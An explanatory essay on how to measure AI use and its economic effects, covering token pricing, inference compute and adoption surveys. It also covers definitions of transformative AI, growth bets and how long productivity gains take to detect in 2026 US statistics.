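# How much AI capability, use and inference it takes before society changes broadly

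## Inference, tokens and the measures of AI use

How soon artificial intelligence (AI) broadly changes society depends on what it can do and how much of it people run. Forecasters disagree about both. Some expect decades of gradual change, and some expect abrupt change within a few years. Others think the total amount of AI work matters less than where people use it.

The evidence available in late 2026 is hard to reconcile. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. OpenAI says about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). Yet in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board analysis mostly completed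 in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on US productivity growth to be small so far.

There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be right. First, AI may still be unable to do enough of the work in ordinary jobs. Its skill at mathematics is weak evidence on this point, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibility that models can solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Second, AI may already be able to do much ordinary work, but firms may run too little of it to change national statistics. Third, the effects may take time because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, described research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that places AI's slow start in a century-old pattern of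 delay.

Each explanation for why AI has not yet changed society broadly leads to a different forecast. If models are not capable enough, a better one could bring large effects soon after its release. If too little AI is running, the timing depends on the supply and price of computing. If the effects are delayed, better models and more chips would not speed them up much. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much AI people use, and the usual measures can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same firm.

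### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to continue a piece of text. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the parameters until its predictions improve. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, as happens each time someone asks ChatGPT a question. Data centres also do a third kind of work, which Carollo and colleagues list as research. Much of it consists of small training runs that test new methods before the developer commits to a large run. Because training and research also need chips, a company never uses all of its chips to serve users.

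Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (Writers often use the same abbreviation for FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.) By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, the small piece of text that a model handles at one time, and training takes about six. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model calculates its output, while training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computing.

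Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. As a rule of thumb, inference then takes 200 billion FLOP per token and training takes 600 billion. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a little below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act places additional requirements on a general-purpose model, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Once users have put 30 trillion tokens through the model, inference has used as much compute as training, and the total keeps growing with use. The rule of thumb suits short requests. Long requests take more compute per token because the model has to relate each new token to all the text before it.

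### Input, cached input and output tokens

OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies by language, and different models can count different numbers of tokens in the same passage. Gemini models also convert images and other non-text material into tokens, according to Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens*.

Suppliers charge different rates for three types of token. Input tokens are what the model reads, such as a question, its accompanying instructions and any attached documents. Cached input tokens are input that the model has already processed in an earlier request with the same opening, so the supplier can reuse the stored intermediate results. Output tokens are what the model writes. They cost the most because the model can process a long input in parallel but has to produce its output one token at a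 time. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they reply, and the user pays for these reasoning tokens as output but may not see them.

OpenAI's rate card for large business customers shows how far apart the types are. A million tokens on GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models, cost $10 as input, $1 as cached input and $50 as output. The charge for a request is

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

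On Astra, a request with 10,000 tokens of new input, 90,000 of cached input and 2,000 of output costs 29 cents: 10 for the new input, 9 for the cached input and 10 for the output. Output makes up 2 per cent of the tokens but about a third of the cost. GPT-6 Luna, on the same price list, charges a hundredth of Astra's rate for each type of token, so an identical request costs about 0.3 cents. Prices include the supplier's margin and are only a rough guide to the computing used, but with differences this large, one can learn little from a token count without knowing the model and the type of token.

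OpenAI and Google count output tokens differently. OpenAI's count can include reasoning tokens, whereas Google's interface reports "thinking" tokens separately, along with counts for cached content and tool use. Anyone who adds up figures from both companies has to check what each one covers. For the same work, a total that includes cached input may be many times larger than one that covers only output.

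### Agents

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools, without a person prompting each step. The model itself only reads and writes tokens. When it writes a command, such as one to search a folder or run a program, the software around it carries out the command and adds the result to the record of the task. The model then reads the record and writes its next command, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

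This cycle makes agents use many tokens, especially cached input. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The finished record is 50,000 tokens long, but the model rereads the earlier part at every step, from nothing at step 1 to 49,000 tokens at step 50. That adds up to 1,000 × (50 × 49 ÷ 2), or 1,225,000 tokens of reading. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that figure. Nearly all of it is text the model has already processed, so with caching the bill grows much more slowly than the token count.

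### Why each use costs computing again

Ordinary software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. A spreadsheet program that suits one accountant can serve a million more, mostly on computers they already own. Ord observes that language models have partly followed this pattern, with large development costs up front and comparatively low costs for each further customer. Those further costs are still appreciable, because every answer requires a new run through the model's parameters and takes up chip time that can't be used for anything else.

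At a fixed price per token, the cost per use also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Since 2024 developers have built models that give better answers when they use more tokens for reasoning, and a difficult mathematical problem might take 1,000 times as much inference as a simple one. Ord notes that if a new model gets its ability from a hundredfold increase in inference per task, the same stock of chips can serve only 1 per cent as many tasks as it could if the ability had come from training alone. A company may therefore be able to demonstrate a skill well before it can offer that skill to every willing customer.

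Developers can often use more computing in training to reduce the computing needed for inference, or the reverse. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If it used 10 units for training instead, it could provide the same quality with only 10 for inference, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. This tradeoff works only over a limited range and varies by task. Where it works, heavy demand for a model gives the developer a reason to train it more, so that each use takes less computing.

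### Computing power in H100-equivalents

Data centres contain many kinds of chip, and a plain count would give old and new chips equal weight. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (8-bit operations use low-precision numbers, which are enough for much AI work.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

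The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. A chip generating text must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it may sit idle while it waits. Two data centres with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore produce quite different numbers of output tokens per second. A company's total also depends on whether the count covers chips it owns or chips it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from cloud companies, while Google rents out a large part of what it owns or uses it for other purposes, so that part is not available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

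### Adoption, intensity of use and deployment volume

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Intensity of use is how much an adopter uses it, in hours, tasks or tokens. Deployment volume is the total amount of AI use by people and firms, in tokens, computing or spending. It equals the number of potential users times adoption times average intensity.

Two invented firms each have 1,000 employees, 400 of whom use AI every working day. At Firm A, each user asks a chatbot five short questions a day. At Firm B, each user gives longer jobs to agents. The costs below are based on the GPT-6 Astra rates.

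| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption among employees | 40% | 40% |
| Input tokens per user per day | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Cached input tokens per user per day | 0 | 450,000 |
| Output tokens per user per day | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All tokens, whole firm, per day | 2 million | 200 million |
| Cost, whole firm, per day | $52 | $540 |

A survey of adoption would count these firms equally. Firm B uses a hundred times as much AI as Firm A by total tokens, about ten times as much by spending, and five times as much by output tokens. All three figures are correct, but spending is probably the best guide to the load on the chips, because providers charge less for cached input, which takes little computing. Measuring adoption by firm can also mislead, because a company of 10,000 people may count as an adopter when one department has a subscription.

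Deployment volume covers inference that serves users' requests. Ord distinguishes this from inference during training, in which a developer runs one model to produce training data for another. Both use the same chips, so a developer's total inference can rise steeply without any more AI work reaching the economy.

### Productivity

A large volume of AI work is not necessarily valuable, because an agent uses tokens even when it fails at a job. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* accordingly lists three things economists must examine: adoption, intensity, and how much AI raises output on the individual tasks people use it for.

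The two standard measures for the economy as a whole are labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Capital here means buildings, machines, software and the like. A country that builds many data centres may raise its labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity, because the extra output came from extra equipment. Both measures depend on what statisticians can record as output. Lichtenberg reports that one of the St. Louis researchers suggested AI may already be producing real gains that cannot be seen in the official figures.

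## What counts as a broad societal change

Forecasters who disagree about when AI will change society often have changes of different sizes in mind. One may mean half a percentage point of extra economic growth a year and another a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so both could be right. Four definitions are in common use, and some are much easier to check than others.

### Four definitions

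The smallest change is a detectable rise in productivity growth. In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimated that output per person in the leading economies had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. If AI raised that to 3 per cent for 15 years, people would end up about 16 per cent richer than they would otherwise have been. Governments would welcome the extra revenue, but daily life could look much the same.

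Other forecasters look at employment and wages. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters. In its fastest scenarios for AI progress, US growth could reach rates not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of adults would work or look for work. Pay can also shift without mass job losses. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme scenario from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, in which workers' share of national income falls from 60 per cent to about 45 per cent. Unemployment might also jump while output hardly changed, for example if AI took over the work of a million people who then found no other jobs.

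Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times today's rate of about 3 per cent. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter test, which requires world output in one year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. It also requires statistics at least as good as those of today's rich countries.

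The largest change is a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about such a transition. Under his more detailed definition, AI can qualify by doing everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind the transition, or by doing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half its wages in 2016. An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons can also qualify by driving the transition itself.

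Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who hear the term imagine something much smaller than Open Philanthropy means. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death or the two world wars.

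Other writers use the term for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI "narrowly transformative" if it could irreversibly change one field, as nuclear weapons changed war. They call it "transformative" if it could change most of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" only if it would match the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative" for AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. A forecast of transformative AI can therefore mean a change on the scale of electricity or an economy that doubles every three or four years.

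Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages also concerns what AI can do, so a developer could meet it by training a model that no employer had yet used. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates capability from impact, because regulation or scarce equipment could hold back the effects of a very capable system for decades. Davidson also distinguishes being able to do a task from being able to automate it fully, which requires enough computing to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could do half of all mental tasks could not fully automate them if the world's chips could run only one copy.

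The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend asking what people's incomes will be in 15 years and working back to the growth rate. Incomes double in 15 years with growth of only 4.7 per cent a year, and Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 per cent as already massive (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026).

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
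| 2% (long-run rate per person) | 35 | 1.3 |
| 3% (one point faster) | 23 | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 | 51 |

### A wager on 15 per cent

In August 2026 Moll bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real output per person rises by at least 15 per cent in any one year up to the end of 2033; otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent.

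The bettors compare each quarter with the highest quarter recorded at least a year earlier. Suppose output per person stands at 100, falls to 90 in a recession and recovers to 104 a year later. It has grown by more than 15 per cent over that year but is only 4 per cent above its old peak, so MacAskill's side does not win. The bettors also agreed to use the official US series, to wait for the government's third estimate if a result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, and to count only humans in the population even if statisticians later include AI systems.

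We can infer what each side means from the bet's terms more reliably than we can infer what each side believes from the odds. An extra $40,000 may matter less to people in an economy growing that fast, so the fast-growth side might demand better odds than its beliefs require. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) described the disagreement as genuine and sided with Moll.

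A sharp threshold can also produce an odd result. If output per person grew by 14 per cent every year from 2028 to 2033, it would more than double, but Moll would still win. The terms also don't require AI to be the cause, although it is hard to think of anything else that could cause such fast growth.

Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes another wager, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, that uses the 130 per cent line for world output by 2043, with a similar line for world energy consumption as an alternative. Energy consumption has the advantage that it can be measured without a price index. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to judge world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and he decides what is plausible. This avoids the faults of official figures but makes one of the bettors the judge.

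### Growth from building and growth from use

GDP counts the buildings and equipment that firms buy as investment. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, $6 billion of it on imported chips, the project adds $4 billion to US GDP that year, whether or not anyone runs a model there. If the company spends the same amount the next year, it adds nothing to GDP growth, because investment contributes to growth only when it rises.

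Using AI can have a more lasting effect. If an insurer's staff use AI to settle in four hours the claims that used to take them five, their output per hour rises by 25 per cent and stays higher after construction ends.

Only economic growth from using AI shows whether AI work is changing the economy. Investment reflects what companies expect and makes more inference possible, but chips don't change anyone's job until they are used. Construction also affects the economy, for example by raising the price of electricity and memory chips, but it would have many of the same effects if the buildings served another purpose.

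The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. Before imports are subtracted, that increase is about as large as the yearly productivity gain many economists hope to get from using AI. It is far too small to settle the wager, since investment would have to rise more than tenfold in a year to produce 15 per cent growth.

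Total factor productivity, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes every year, removes part of the confusion because extra machines alone do not raise it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that the measure separates productivity from capital imperfectly. Statisticians may credit a gain from AI to capital when it belongs to productivity, or the reverse, and they often miss what firms spend on reorganising. The paper suggests checking whether productivity grows faster in industries more exposed to AI, and whether employment changes for workers in exposed jobs. The Kansas City Fed made a similar comparison and found that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that AI adoption explains only a small part of the overall pickup.

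Using AI may raise economic growth only temporarily. The New York Fed's *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a lasting increase in its growth rate. If AI made the economy 10 per cent more productive over a decade and then added nothing more, annual growth would be about one percentage point higher for ten years and then return to normal. During those ten years, the figures could look the same as they would at the start of a permanent acceleration.

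### How long a gain takes to show

Productivity growth moves up and down from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. Let s be the typical size of these movements (the standard deviation of annual growth) and d the true gain. Averaging over n years shrinks the noise to s ÷ √n. By a common convention, a gain is visible once it is twice as large as the remaining noise, which happens after

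n = (2s ÷ d)² years

With s at 1.2 percentage points, a gain of half a point takes about 23 years to see. A gain of 1 point takes about 6 years, and a gain of 2 points takes less than 2 years.

The official US index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* is slightly noisier than that. Its annual growth from 1988 to 2019 has a standard deviation of 1.27 points. Including the years to 2024 raises this to 1.45, mostly because measured productivity jumped by 5.5 per cent in 2020 and fell by 1.6 per cent in 2022. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks the pandemic swing was probably mostly measurement error, which favours the lower figure.

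| True gain in annual growth | s = 1.2 | s = 1.27 (to 2019) | s = 1.45 (to 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 23 years | 26 years | 34 years |
| 1 point | 5.8 years | 6.5 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 points | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |

Syverson puts US productivity growth at about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and 2.2 per cent since the middle of 2022. With s at 1.2, it takes about 12 years of data to establish a difference of 0.7 points, and only about four have passed. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 points a year, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*. By the same formula, an effect that small would take over a thousand years to detect, so national statistics could never confirm his estimate, though they could refute it if growth rose enough.

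The formula's estimate of the wait is optimistic. Economists have only an even chance of seeing the gain by the stated year, and raising that chance to 80 per cent roughly doubles the wait. The formula also assumes that they know what growth would have been without AI. If they have to estimate this from the 12 years before the change, a 1-point gain takes about 11 years to see instead of 6, and a half-point gain never becomes visible, because no amount of later data can make up for the uncertainty about the earlier rate.

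Another assumption is that each year's noise is independent of the last, but the official index gives reason to doubt this. Growth was above its long-run average in every year from 1998 to 2005 and below it in every year from 2011 to 2018. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) treats such stretches as separate regimes, each with its own underlying rate. Because the US economy has sped up and slowed down for years at a time without modern AI, a faster trend alone would not show that AI was the cause.

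The regime-based model used by the Cleveland Fed (2025) detected the shifts of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. Such models can seem to detect shifts faster than the simple formula, but these shifts were large. Growth in the official index averaged 1.6 per cent a year in the ten years to 1997 and 3.3 per cent in the next eight, and the formula also gives about two years for a gain of that size.

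Revisions make the most recent figures even less reliable. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annualised productivity growth in the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Governments may not be able to wait for certainty, but acting early is also risky. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its baseline in February 2026. If that gain does not occur, policies that relied on it will cost more than lawmakers expected.

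### Changes that output figures miss

Some of the most visible changes of 2026 would barely affect GDP, even if statisticians measured it perfectly. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may also be more likely to seek out an AI friend. When a teenager talks to a free chatbot instead of a friend, GDP barely changes because neither conversation involves a sale.

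Schools are another example. New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils in September 2026, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). National accounts value public schooling largely by what it costs to provide, so if AI changes how much pupils learn, GDP stays the same until they start work.

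Election advertising involves sales, but small ones. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put spending on these ads in that year's US midterms at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The ratio is so high because spending in 2024 was only about $60,000. The $187 million is a negligible share of a roughly $30 trillion economy, but it would matter a great deal if the ads changed who won.

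None of these examples meets a definition based on growth. They come closest to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "narrowly transformative", which doesn't require an effect on total output but does require a practically irreversible change. A school district can lift a ban, and legislators can restrict advertisements. Habits of friendship formed in adolescence might be harder to undo, but it is too early to know.

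GDP also leaves out some of the value people get from free and cheap services. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay $40 a month for a chatbot and gets it free has a surplus of $40 a month, none of which is included in GDP. Researchers can estimate this surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give the service up. According to a column in Gulf Times, the late economist Martin Feldstein observed a similar gap with smartphones, which became thousands of times more powerful than the largest computers of the 1960s while the telecoms sector's share of GDP hardly changed.

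The same column points out that heavy use of AI can also leave consumers no better off. If rival firms all use large numbers of tokens to write more persuasive marketing, their efforts may cancel out.

Falling prices make AI's growth hard to see. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by a factor of 13 a year since 2023, so users could buy 13 times as much for the same money. The newsletter Import AI quotes researchers who put the US AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025 and its quality-adjusted growth at roughly 2,600 per cent a year, a 27-fold increase. This growth rate depends heavily on the value placed on better answers, and it does not mean that users were 27 times better off.

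### A threshold or a slope

Each of these definitions sets a threshold, but there may be no real threshold in how society changes. Those who expect one point to feedback. Once AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research, extra output can pay for more AI, which produces still more output. Growth could therefore stay ordinary for years and then rise sharply within a few more. Davidson measures how abrupt the rise would be by how long growth takes to go from 5 to 20 per cent a year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls the change slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow change, by his definition, includes four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year.

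The opposing view is that change builds up gradually and people notice it late. The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), argued that GDP at best lags behind structural change. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official figures, and the income gains were surprisingly modest when they did. Even the Industrial Revolution looks gradual up close. By the estimates Davidson uses, the doubling time of world output fell from 223 years around 1820 to 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913.

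The detection formula shows how a gradual increase could be mistaken for a threshold. Suppose AI adds 0.1 points to annual growth in its first year, 0.2 in its second, and so on. With s at 1.2, the average gain would become visible after about 13 years, when AI was already adding 1.3 points a year. Newspapers might then report a sudden boom, even though the increase had been steady.

People's choice between these views may depend on their starting beliefs. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists differ more in these than in their beliefs about AI. In an example from Davidson's report, someone who begins with the last 150 years sees steady growth of about 2 per cent in output per person and expects more of the same, while someone who begins with the last 10,000 years sees world growth speeding up. A simple curve fitted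 to the longer record reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson does not use either extrapolation as a forecast by itself.

The recent record is more reliable and suggests gradual change, but it includes no technology that could take over research, so it is a poor test of the feedback argument. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also raise the possibility that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change without smaller changes first. In that case, a steady GDP trend would not be evidence that the change was far off.

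## How widely AI is used in 2026 and what effects are measured

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from about a fifth to nearly four fifths, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. Estimates of the time people spend using it vary less, and all are low. The measured effects are also small, except on investment.

### Firms, workers and weekly users

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the latest six surveys by firm size. By early October 2026, 41 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 21 per cent of firms with five to nine. The trade publication TechInformed reports that 95 per cent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the rate for all firms must lie between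 about 21 and 25 per cent.

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that wrote its advertisements with a chatbot could reasonably have said no. The Bureau now asks about use in any business function. Among large firms the rate was about 12 per cent in September 2025 under the old question and about 30 per cent in February 2026 under the new one. It rose about 11 points more over the next eight months. If it also rose at that pace between September and February, growth in use would account for about 7 of the 18 points between the two surveys, and the new wording for the other 11.

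The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", and explains that this is the new name for AI. Some owners who use a chatbot may hesitate to say they use "Super Intelligence", so later results may not be comparable with earlier ones either.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI. In another survey, about 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) in their jobs. About 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to senior managers who answered the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

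Firm size explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent, which TechInformed attributes to large employers adopting earlier and employing more people. Firms with fewer than 50 employees provide 26.6 per cent of jobs. Even if larger firms had all adopted AI at the October 2026 rate for firms with 250 or more employees, only about 36 per cent of workers would have been at firms that used AI.

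Much of the rest probably comes from the questions. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of technologies, including robotics and older kinds of machine learning, and counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any of them (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). A list reminds people of technologies they would otherwise forget. Allen adds that some respondents know more than others about what happens in their firm, and that some may not want to seem outdated.

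Figures from surveys of workers fall between these extremes. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, 45 per cent of workers said in May 2026 that they used generative AI for their job, up from 33 per cent in August 2024 (Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026)). The polling company Gallup asked 23,717 employees in February 2026 about AI of any kind. Half used it in their job, but only 28 per cent did so a few times a week or more, and 13 per cent every day (TechRadar's *New Gallup survey finds half of all US employees now use AI* (2026)).

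| Survey | Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 5–9 employees | Firm that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 21% |
| Census Bureau, 250 or more employees | Firm that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Worker whose firm uses any listed AI technology | November 2025 | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Worker who uses generative AI for the job | May 2026 | 45% |
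| Gallup, any use | Employee who uses AI in the job | February 2026 | 50% |
| Gallup, daily use | Employee who uses AI every day in the job | February 2026 | 13% |

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people worldwide. This count includes people who ask only one question a week. The surveys of individuals that Yotzov and colleagues reviewed suggest that only about half of people's AI use is for work, so the count is a better measure of how far AI has spread than of its economic importance.

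Both the Census figures and the Real-Time Population Survey have risen since November 2025, when adoption seemed to be stalling. That month, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the Census figures had dipped, most sharply at the largest firms, and that a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues showed use at work falling from 46 to 37 per cent in three months. A fall that steep is more likely to come from sampling than from millions of people giving up a tool. The article also reported that the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day rose only from 12.1 per cent in August 2024 to 12.6 per cent a year later, so most of that year's new users were occasional ones.

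### Hours of use

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues also asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia how long they personally used AI. In a typical week, 28 per cent did not use it, 41 per cent used it for up to an hour, 24 per cent for one to five hours and 7 per cent for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours, or just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. In the researchers' separate survey of American employees, the average was about 1.8 hours.

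Use is growing fast from this low level. British executives used AI for an average of 0.9 hours a week in early 2025. Less than a year later, they averaged 1.4 hours, and the share who never used it at work had fallen from 45 to 25 per cent.

Hours of use will become a worse measure as agents spread. Someone who spends ten minutes giving an agent a job that then runs for three hours may report only ten minutes. The error is probably small for now, because most people use AI for at most an hour or two a week.

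In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the Real-Time Population Survey to find out which tasks people use AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a US government database, and asked which ones they regularly did and which of those they had used generative AI to help with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

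AI use is common across occupations but limited within most of them. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40 per cent do at least half use it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) puts the share of tasks for which at least half of workers use AI even lower, at less than 3 per cent. Even for the most common uses, such as reading documents to gather technical information, only about 60 per cent of workers use AI, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*.

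If a model can help one analyst write a research report, it can probably help another who does the same work without it. So the models' limited ability cannot be the whole reason for low use, or for AI not having had larger effects. It may still explain much of the low use, particularly in manual work and personal services, where Bick and colleagues found the lowest rates. They suggest that liability may also hold people back in work that involves care or safety.

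### The most that today's use could add

The share of work done with AI sets a rough ceiling on the time it can be saving. Suppose workers use AI in a share h of all work hours, and each of those hours would have taken 1 + s hours without it. Then

gain in output per hour = h × s

Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated from the Real-Time Population Survey that h was between 1 and 5 per cent in late 2024. A year later it was just under 6 per cent, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. Survey respondents who used generative AI in the past week also estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Across all workers, including those who do not use AI, the reported savings were 2.0 per cent of work hours in the last quarter of 2025 (FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). That makes s about one third, meaning that an hour of work with AI replaced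 about an hour and 20 minutes of work without it.

gain in output per hour = 0.06 × 0.33 ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent

Reported time savings from AI were 2.16 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62 per cent a year earlier. Only the increase adds to growth, so time savings could have added at most about 0.54 percentage points to US productivity growth over that year.

Annual productivity growth typically varies by about 1.27 points for reasons other than AI, so by the detection formula given earlier, a steady gain of 0.54 points a year would take about 22 years to detect. We can't yet tell from national statistics whether AI is saving as much time as workers believe.

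The actual gain is probably smaller than 2 per cent. People who finish early may take a longer break, and nobody can observe how long a task would have taken without AI. Extra working time also adds less to output when firms do not add equipment. The Tribune reported that labour received 53.0 per cent of US business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. At that share, and on standard assumptions, a 2.16 per cent saving in labour would raise output by only about 1.1 per cent at first.

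The calculation also leaves out better work, new products and software that handles a customer without an employee, because it counts only the time workers save on work they would have done anyway. These omissions could put the true effect above the ceiling, although at today's level of use they would have to be large to change the overall conclusion.

Heavier use matters more than wider use in these figures. In an earlier round, generative AI users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their hours, about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. Even if every worker had saved that much, the total saving would have been only 5.4 per cent of hours. But a third of daily users saved at least four hours a week, compared with about one in ten of those who used AI on only one day.

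### What executives report

In the four-country survey, 89 per cent of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the past three years, and the average reported gain was 0.29 per cent. At the same time, workers were reporting a saving about seven times as large.

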